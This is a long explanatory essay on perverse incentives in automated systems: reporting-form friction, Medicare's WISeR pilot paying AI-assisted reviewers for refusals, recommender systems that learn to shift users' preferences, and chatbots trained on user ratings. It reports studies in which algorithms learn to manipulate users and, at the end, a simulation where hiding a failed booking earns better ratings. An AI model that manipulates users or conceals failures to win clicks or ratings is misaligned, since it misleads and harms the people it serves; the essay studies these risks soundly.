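Platforms have a good reason to make reporting take some effort. People report posts by accident, because they disagree with them, or to silence others. Syrian journalists and activists described "electronic armies" loyal to Bashar al-Assad, then the country's president, that flagged dissidents' posts to get them removed, according to MPR News. If reporting takes one tap, such campaigns become easier, and reviewers have less time for real threats.

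Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports a day and lengthens its form. The added friction may not stop the right reports, because a frightened teenager may give up on a 20-screen form that an organized group would complete.

| Reports | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 300 | 150 |
| Mistaken | 500 | 100 |
| Organized campaign | 200 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 |
| Share that are valid | 30% | 35% |

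With these invented numbers, the longer form cuts the queue by more than half and raises the share of reports that reviewers find valid, but it also loses half the valid reports. A manager looking only at the queue would reasonably conclude that the form filters out bad reports. The form would have been a clear improvement if 290 of the 300 valid reports had remained, but the queue doesn't show how many were lost.

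The platform can find that number because a user normally starts a report from a particular post, so the software can record which post she was reporting when she gave up. Reviewers can then judge a random sample of those posts for each step of the form. Suppose 1,000 people reach a screen that asks for a legal explanation, and 400 leave. If 120 of the 400 who left and 180 of the 600 who continued were reporting illegal posts, the screen has lost 40% of the valid reports without raising the share of reports that are valid. If only 10 of the 400 were reporting illegal posts, the screen has lost about 5% of the valid reports and is filtering out mostly invalid ones, as intended. A platform worried about campaigns could also investigate accounts with unusual numbers of reports, as a user suggested for Intercom's billing, instead of slowing everyone down.

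This check misses people who never start a report, so a platform also needs a trial that gives randomly chosen users a shorter form. Mozilla ran a similar trial with YouTube users. Participants with its one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data noisy. Among participants who had sent 50 or fewer pieces of feedback, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Making feedback easier roughly doubled its volume, but Mozilla did not test whether the extra clicks were as well considered as the others.

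Outsiders can test only part of a platform's reporting system. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, researchers identified hateful posts, watched whether Facebook removed them unprompted, and then tried its reporting and appeals tools. Tests like this show what a platform does with a finished report, but they can't show how many ordinary users would have given up on the form, because the researchers are determined to finish it.

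Meta's new form, due by the end of March 2027, could provide some of the missing evidence. Reports of illegal content will probably increase once reporting takes two clicks, but the number reviewers uphold will be more useful. If that number hardly changes, the old form was mostly filtering out bad reports. If it doubles while the amount of illegal content stays about the same, the old form was also filtering out about half of the valid ones.

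## Medicare's pilot that pays AI reviewers a share of averted spending

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are at least 65 or have a disability. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, doctors usually treat a patient first and file a claim afterward. Private insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they won't pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, required prior authorization in 2023.

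On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. In each state, a private firm uses AI to help review requests for these treatments. The firm earns a share of what Medicare saves on the requests it refuses and nothing for the ones it approves.

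The case for the pilot, as its critic Yaver (2026) describes it in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, which can encourage them to order too many. A reviewer who earns money from refusals has the opposite incentive. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims have neither incentive, because CMS reimburses them for the cost of their reviews, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

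### From request to refusal

A doctor in a pilot state can ask the firm for approval before treating a patient. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the firm should normally decide within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient. She can also treat the patient without asking, but then the firm reviews her claim before Medicare pays it, and she isn't paid if the firm refuses it.

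Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review it before the firm can refuse it. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. She can't appeal yet, because Medicare's appeals process deals with denied claims, and she has nothing to claim for until she treats the patient. To appeal, she has to treat the patient, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and risk losing the appeal. If she won't take that risk, her patient has to rely on resubmission.

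### How CMS calculates the fee

CMS starts from a *regional benchmark*, usually the average amount Medicare paid over the previous 12 months for visits in that state that included the treatment. CMS then applies a *discount* equal to the share of 2025 claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. Medicare was already saving that money before the pilot, so the firm gets no credit for it.

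The firm receives 25% of the benchmark that remains after the discount, adjusted for quality. A firm that scores at least 85% on CMS's quality measures keeps the whole fee. A score from 60% to 84% reduces the fee by 5%, and a lower score reduces it by 10%. The fee is therefore *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*, where *B* is the benchmark, *d* the discount and *q* the quality multiplier. The following calculation uses an invented benchmark of $500 and an invented discount of 20%.

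| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | $500 |
| After the 20% discount | $400 |
| Firm's 25% share | $100 |
| Fee with a top quality score | $100 |
| Fee with the lowest quality score | $90 |

The discount is a spending baseline that estimates what Medicare would have saved without the firm. It does not measure whether the patient needed the treatment.

Fees for expensive treatments can be much higher. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF, found that nerve-stimulator services cost an average of $17,200 in 2024. A fee of a quarter of that would be $4,300 before the discount.

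CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of each quarter before it settles the fees. The firm gets no fee if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the first decision and wins approval, and CMS takes the fee back if a later appeal succeeds. The firm earns nothing extra for refusing the same request again. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this rule as one payment per patient for each treatment, which should encourage firms to decide correctly the first time.

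The guide is less strict than that summary suggests. A request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so refusing it can earn a second fee. Approving it does not appear to cancel the first fee. If a patient is refused an injection and then gets it five months later, the firm may therefore still be paid for saving Medicare the cost of it.

Under the guide, a firm can also refuse a request because of technical errors. CMS describes the fee as payment for refusing requests that do not meet its coverage criteria, but the guide's conditions for payment do not explicitly exclude refusals for technical errors.

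### What a wrong refusal earns

Suppose a firm receives a valid request for a treatment and would earn a $100 fee if its refusal stood. Approving the request earns nothing. If the firm refuses, the doctor has a 20% chance of getting the decision reversed, and the firm spends an extra $15 on clinicians' time, letters and resubmissions. On average, wrongly refusing the request earns the firm 0.8 × $100 − $15, or $65, more than approving it.

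These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how persistent the doctor is.

| Request | Fee | Chance of reversal | Average gain from a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, clinic often gives up | $100 | 20% | $65 |
| Injection, clinic rarely gives up | $100 | 90% | −$5 |
| Implant, clinic rarely gives up | $4,300 | 90% | $415 |

With a $100 fee, a wrong refusal loses the reviewer money only if the chance of reversal exceeds 85%. With a $4,300 fee and the same handling cost, the chance would have to exceed 99.6%. Unlimited resubmission therefore protects patients well only when their clinic has staff to keep trying.

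The firm earns its full fee when a doctor asks for approval, is refused and gives up, but nothing when she finds the process so tiresome that she never asks. As with Intercom's chatbot, the firm gets paid when people don't pursue the matter further after its answer.

CMS also audits decisions for accuracy. The $65 refusal becomes unprofitable only if these audits add an expected penalty of more than $65. If they catch one wrong refusal in 20, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $1,300.

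The quality multiplier can do this only up to a point. A firm that makes 1,000 rightful refusals in a quarter, all of which stand, earns $100,000. If wrong refusals push its quality score into the lowest band, it loses $10,000 of that. But each wrong refusal still brings in an average of 0.8 × $90 − $15, or $57, so about 175 of them make up the loss. Every further wrong refusal adds $57, because the multiplier can't fall below 90%.

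CMS can also withhold payments or end a firm's contract, and these penalties could easily be large enough to deter wrong refusals. Suppose the contract is worth $5 million in future profit. A thousand wrong refusals at $65 each would bring in $65,000, but the firm would lose money on average if they raised its risk of losing the contract by more than 1.3 percentage points. Whether firms expect to profit from wrong refusals therefore depends mostly on whether they believe CMS would use these penalties.

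The firms may behave well despite the bad incentive, because the clinicians have professional duties and the firms may value their reputation with other insurers more than a few fees. But software tuned on fee revenue would learn to flag expensive requests from clinics that seldom resubmit. Little is known about how the firms' algorithms work or what data they were trained on, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot.

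### Fewer injections, but which ones?

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million electronic patient records, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. They counted how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted treatments each month, and compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it.

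Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections, the most common targeted treatment, than trends elsewhere would have predicted. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), use of the other targeted treatments was nearly 20% lower.

The raw changes show that the comparison states matter a great deal. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, takes these changes from the *JAMA* paper.

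| Treatments | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments CMS planned to include but never did | −2% | +5% |

Injections fell by only 7% in the pilot states but rose elsewhere, so the shortfall relative to other states is more than 7%. The last row is a check on the method. If something other than prior authorization had reduced treatment in these six states, the treatments that CMS left out should have declined too. Those treatments fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant.

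The pilot very probably reduced treatment. Neprash says the study cannot show whether the care patients didn't get was wasteful or necessary, and almost everything people want to know about the pilot depends on that. Suppose clinics in one area would normally have given 1,000 injections but gave 850.

| | Mostly waste | Mostly needed care |
|---|---|---|
| Missing injections that would not have helped | 120 | 30 |
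| Missing injections that would have helped | 30 | 120 |
| Fall in injections | 15% | 15% |
| Medicare's saving at $500 each | $75,000 | $75,000 |

In the left column, the pilot spared 120 people a spinal injection that would not have helped them, while in the right column it left 120 people with pain that an injection would have eased. The researchers' count of injections and Medicare's saving are the same in both cases. If firms refused the same number of requests in each case, their fees would also be the same, unless reversals or audits identified the mistaken refusals.

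Levin-Scherz calls the missing treatments "low value care" in the title of his post, but the study did not establish that they were. He notes in the post that some patients might benefit from them and that the researchers could not determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful.

The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters. The shortfall in injections fell from about 21% to about 9%, and the shortfall in other treatments fell from 21% to 18%. Neprash and Barnett suggest that clinics and firms were working out problems with a new process, doctors were learning to meet the requirements, or both.

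Doctors could get many more injections approved once they had learned the process, but that doesn't show that the injections missing in the first quarter were needed, because a doctor can also learn how to document an unnecessary injection so that it passes. Some patients probably also got in spring the injection they had requested in winter, which would raise the second-quarter count without showing how many of the remaining missing injections were useful.

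Barnett, who is also a physician, says that if doctors keep adapting, the pilot may change relatively little about who gets care while adding work for everyone. The study calls for later research on the appropriateness of care, patient outcomes, the burden on clinicians, and Medicare's spending.

### Reasons to expect waste

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency drew on existing coverage rules, clinical research and reports by government inspectors to choose the 13 kinds of treatment. Unneeded procedures can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatments where delay would put patients at substantial risk.

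The clearest problem is with skin substitutes. According to KFF, traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. The average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200, while the share of people receiving them grew much less.

Refusing requests for skin substitutes does not lower their price. CMS addressed price separately by setting a national rate of about $127 per square centimeter for most uses in 2026, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024, and it expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Also, most people the pilot affects have other problems. Of the 1.1 million people nationwide who received a targeted treatment in 2024, 86% had some form of orthopedic pain management and only 9% had a skin substitute.

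The best evidence of fraud concerns a treatment that few of these patients receive, so it is weak evidence that the missing back injections were wasteful. Medicare's spending on all the other targeted treatments combined rose by only 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Part B spending as a whole. That doesn't rule out waste, since doctors can overuse a treatment at a steady rate for years.

CMS has also tried to spare careful doctors from review. From July 2026, firms had to begin exempting clinics that submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and get at least 90% of them approved. This should concentrate reviews on clinics with more doubtful requests. But a firm's mistakes affect which clinics qualify. A clinic that submits 10 valid requests, for example, stays under review if the firm wrongly refuses two of them.

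### Evidence that patients lost or waited for needed care

EFF has obtained many of the pilot's internal records through its lawsuit. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages that the group released in September. According to EFF, two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. By comparison, about 207,500 people across all six states received a targeted treatment in all of 2024, although one person can account for several requests.

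CMS picked treatments that it believed doctors overused, and clinics new to the process may have sent incomplete files. Either could help explain why most requests were refused. The refusals would be alarming if most requests were valid, but the count alone isn't enough to tell, so CMS's own reaction is more informative.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six firms between January and March. CMS told Virtix, which covers Washington, that several providers had complained. It also raised questions about the firm's "denial patterns" and cited blank or incomplete decision letters. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold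 payments if the firm missed further deadlines.

Genzeon replied that it took full responsibility and had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the other firms and its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

The backlogs are poor evidence that the fee influenced decisions, because a firm earns nothing from a request stuck in a queue. A rushed start is a better explanation. CMS's questions about Virtix's refusals are more troubling, but the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care. The threat to Innovaccer counts in CMS's favor, since it suggests the agency might use the heavier penalties in its rules.

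The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports that EFF's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas, where 62% won approval initially and 84% did after human review. If the difference came from clinicians correcting the initial result during the mandatory review, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. That would mean the review protects many patients. The complaint contrasts the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, but that rate is not limited to treatments that CMS suspects of overuse.

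The most detailed account of delays comes from a survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association in April. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, includes hospitals' reports that procedures which used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to get approval. At the University of Washington's medical system, replies averaged 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for injections. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when a firm refuses a request. The survey also covers only the opening months, when the *JAMA* study found the largest effects.

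Cantwell's report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on March 4, and he canceled an anniversary cruise because he could not leave the house. Approval came on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, and he has been able to walk again since the injection. Edgerly almost certainly needed the treatment, but his case would barely change the half-year count, because an injection delayed in March can still be counted in April. The firm should also earn no fee for the refusal, since the approval came well within 120 days.

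Some of the burden on patients is never counted. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a quarterly epidural. In February he arrived to learn that he needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

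### What Congress has done

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR effectively transferred decisions on certain claims to the firms. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the pilot took effect, according to Hanson.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then sought to repeal the pilot. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the Senate defeated the attempt in July by a party-line vote of 46 to 50.

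Opposition has come from both parties. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running until at least December 11. The committee had approved a similar ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final spending law.

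On December 8, three days before the stopgap was due to expire, Congress was still assembling a funding bill with about $20 billion in health provisions. *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) lists what doctors, laboratories, hospitals and others stood to gain or lose, and WISeR is not on the list. If the final bill contains no ban, CMS can continue the pilot, which it plans to run through 2031 and may extend to more states and treatments. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, could try again to end it.

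## Recommender systems that change what people want

A firm that reviews Medicare requests can earn a fee when a doctor gives up on getting an injection approved, but the patient still wants the injection. A recommender system could in theory remove the desire too. If the posts it shows people change their tastes, it can raise its score by making those tastes easier to satisfy, and people will then be getting what they want.

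In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks change what people want, rather than learning what each person likes and showing them more of it. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...* quotes Russell: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

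### What the argument needs

Russell's conclusion depends on four premises:

1. People's preferences change.
2. Recommendations help to change them.
3. Training gives the algorithm credit for clicks that come much later, after a preference has changed.
4. Some preferences bring in more clicks than others.

Few people dispute that preferences change. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that newborns lack the preferences of adults. He warns that a machine might gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda shapes people to suit those in power.

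It is more doubtful that recommender systems are trained to give credit for later clicks. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes the core ranking model on most social platforms as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, such as the chance that a user will like or share a post. A model trained only to predict the next click isn't rewarded for making someone click more next month. Reinforcement learning can reward later clicks, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt it. In one known and fairly modest use, Facebook tried it for deciding when to send notifications, but a simpler method that doesn't plan ahead might have worked as well.

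Russell's claim about predictable users also needs a small correction. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. A profitable user reliably clicks on something the platform has plenty of. That may describe political extremists, but it may also describe people who love dog videos.

According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would work as Russell describes, but current ones probably do not. Changing people is hard, so the gain from it might be tiny compared with that from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing a preference from giving someone new information. For example, a person who discovers a cooking channel and watches all of it may have wanted something like it for years.

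### A simulation of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find Russell's strategy if it were available. They call the strategy *user tampering*, a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to get more engagement later.

Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. It has no access to the user's opinions, only to the record of what she clicked. They trained it on five users, who started with these chances of clicking:

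| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, when a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts the same way, and the centrist doesn't react. They based this rule on research suggesting that posts from the other side can harden people's views.

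Suppose each right-wing post shown to the strong-left user multiplies her chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1 (an invented figure). A recommender that shows her only left-wing posts gets an average of 30 × 0.4, or 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, those get an average of only 0.7 clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

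The algorithm, a standard method called Q-learning, learned a plan much like this. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. By the second half these users had moved further left, and it showed them mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist what she already liked. It followed the same plan with users who had not been part of its training.

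The result shows that a recommender can learn to manipulate people without being programmed to. If recommendations change users in ways that lead to more clicks later, an ordinary algorithm rewarded for those clicks can find the strategy by trial and error. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so their result is not evidence that real posts have it. They describe the setting as highly abstract, and they did not test deep Q-learning, which is closer to what companies use.

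They also found that a cruder recommender got similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. They conclude that the algorithm kept learning to tamper even though other policies got similar rewards. But about three of those ten random posts would come from the opposing side and polarize the user by accident, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward a recommender could get without changing its users.

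### Hidden incentives

A designer might train a recommender only on the next click to keep it from changing what users want, but this can hide the incentive to change them without removing it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the incentive can return. The paper distinguishes an incentive that is present, because some behavior would raise the score, from one that is revealed to the algorithm, because its training could lead it to that behavior.

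The simulated news recommender learns to predict which article a user will click. Placing an article at the top of the page makes that type of user more interested in its topic, while users who dislike the article become less likely to come back. Some drift in users' interests and in who visits therefore happens under any training method, and the experiment tests whether one method produces more of it.

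Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They used 20 copies and replaced the worst every ten steps. Each copy still learned only from its immediate predictions, but a copy that had made its users easier to predict was more likely to survive. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed users' interests more. The mix of users also shifted faster, typically until a single type remained. The extra drift appeared only in models that were right more than 60% of the time.

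Losing users can raise a recommender's average accuracy even when nothing else changes. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly for 80% of 50 easy users and 40% of 50 difficult ones, so its accuracy is 60%. If half of the difficult users leave, accuracy rises to 67%, even though no prediction has improved. But the number of correct predictions falls from 60 to 50, so driving users away would lower the recommender's score if the objective were the total instead of the average.

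Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the best results. Even if each version predicts only the next click, selection among them can favor one that changes its users. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating copies of the system among groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. The fix worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

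Both simulations are early demonstrations with a few user types. A team that included Russell later proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that stay closer to how a user's preferences would naturally develop, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Carroll and colleagues have since built a formal model of changing preferences.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, question the assumption that users are passive. In their model, people click less when they notice that their opinions have moved far from where they started. This limits the drift, though friends who keep clicking can still influence them. It also weakens the incentive in Russell's argument, because a platform that pushes such people too far loses their clicks. Both effects depend on people noticing the change and minding it.

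### Exploiting a weakness without changing a want

A feed can also profit from people without changing their preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Each user has fixed tastes, such as a favorite genre, and fixed weaknesses, such as susceptibility to cliffhangers.

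The chance that she finishes a video is e^(−*T* − *W*), where *T* measures how badly it fits her tastes and *W* measures how badly it fits her weaknesses. Its value to her, 10 − 100*T*, depends only on her tastes. A value below zero means she would have been better off doing something else. The two videos are invented.

| | *T* | *W* | Chance she finishes it | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
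| Good documentary | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
| Mediocre show full of cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender system scored on how many videos people finish picks mediocre ones. In simulations with 150 users, a system that knew both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and the average value to them was about −2.4. When a system always chose what they would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3. A system that started out knowing only users' tastes served them better at first, then worse as it learned their weaknesses.

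The user who watches the mediocre show still prefers the documentary, so the feed has come closer to redirecting her than to dissolving her preference. A survey could reveal the problem by asking which video she would rather have seen. If the feed had changed her tastes, she would sincerely name the show.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that behavior often comes before a preference and helps create it. Someone who watches cliffhangers every night because she can't stop may come to like them, and click data alone would not show when that happened.

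### Experiments on real feeds

The best recent evidence that feeds change people's opinions comes from a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026).

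Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
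| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is small for one person but could matter across a large platform. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

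The effects did not reverse when people left the algorithmic feed. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since about three times as many people started on that feed as on the chronological one. But Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the same people onto the algorithmic feed and then off it. As they acknowledge, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

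The researchers suggest that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 8% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 12% of those who switched to the algorithm. People who followed those accounts will still see their posts after returning to the chronological feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models that return similarly, as a change in how people divide their attention among accounts they already know.

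This could also explain why an earlier study with Meta found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. If the algorithm had already changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, turning it off would not undo those changes.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports another experiment suggesting that following different accounts can change opinions. Researchers used quiz-based incentives to encourage young Americans to follow selected video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. The researchers chose the creators, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an engagement algorithm would choose.

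In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test changes to the ranking itself, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election. Some people kept the normal ranking, while others got one of five alternatives, such as one that favored posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. This included a 1.5-point reduction, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between how people rated their own party and the other one. The alternatives also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse.

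People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit under the new rankings but about 19 seconds more per day on X. The X result counts against the claim that platforms profit from polarized users, since people there became less hostile and used the platform more. It doesn't refute the claim, because they may have stayed longer because of the new posts rather than their changed attitudes.

Experiments like these are more informative than much of the older debate. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for the first three ideas mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently.

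### Did the objective select the change?

Evidence that a feed changes people does not show that its objective selected the change because it made them easier to serve. X's algorithm may favor conservative activists because their posts attract clicks immediately. The posts it promoted had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. In either case, people's opinions would shift even if the shift did not benefit the platform.

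The X experiment found more engagement among people who switched to the algorithm, but a more entertaining feed would also increase engagement among people whose opinions didn't change. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Pandey and Milli) describes a randomized experiment on whether Twitter's pursuit of engagement causes it to amplify divisive posts. Even a clear yes would not show whether training favored those posts because they got immediate clicks or because of how they changed the reader.

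A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* proposes a way to test whether recommenders show extreme content because it makes people's views more predictable. The commenter asks whether training would still produce a recommender that shows as much extreme content if that content did not have this effect, and guesses that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

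Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering with almost the same test. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations never affected users' later preferences. The case of their centrist user comes close to such a world because her preferences couldn't move. In that case, the algorithm didn't recommend posts she disliked.

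A company can't stop its users from changing, but it could get fairly close to this test. It could train one recommender on immediate clicks and another on each user's clicks over six months, then randomly assign new users to one or the other. Suppose the first gets 30 clicks per 100 posts throughout, while the second gets 25 in the first month and 36 in the sixth. The second recommender's pattern of fewer clicks early and more later would fit Russell's argument, but it would also fit a harmless explanation, in which the recommender spends the first month learning what people like.

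The company could tell these apart by showing both groups the same posts at the end. The two groups should click about equally often if the second recommender had only learned people's tastes, but its users should click more if it had made them easier to serve. The company would have to include people who had left the platform. Otherwise, the second group might click more only because the users who were harder to serve had left.

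Even then, the gain could be a side effect of posts that training chose for other reasons. To check, the company would need to retrain the second recommender, rewarding it only for clicks that users would have made with their original tastes. This is difficult because it requires a good model of those tastes and of how they would have changed anyway. If the retrained recommender stopped showing the posts that had changed people, that would be strong evidence for Russell's explanation. If it kept showing them, training had probably chosen them for clicks that didn't depend on changing users' tastes.

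## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Chatbot developers can ask users what they like, while developers of recommender systems have to infer it from clicks. ChatGPT, for example, lets users give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and OpenAI has trained models on these ratings. Ratings look like a better guide than clicks because they record users' own judgments of the answers, but users have to judge with what they know at the time, and some of that may have come from the chatbot.

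Developers have mostly paid people to rate chatbots' answers. User ratings are free, and training on them can make customers happier and adapt a chatbot to each of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes these advantages, then uses simulations to test what else a chatbot might learn from such ratings.

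### A booking that always fails

In one simulation, a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error every time. The user can't see the error, and she tends to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it.

The chatbot cannot get her the booking. The most useful thing it can do is tell her the tool failed, so she can phone the restaurant or try again tomorrow.

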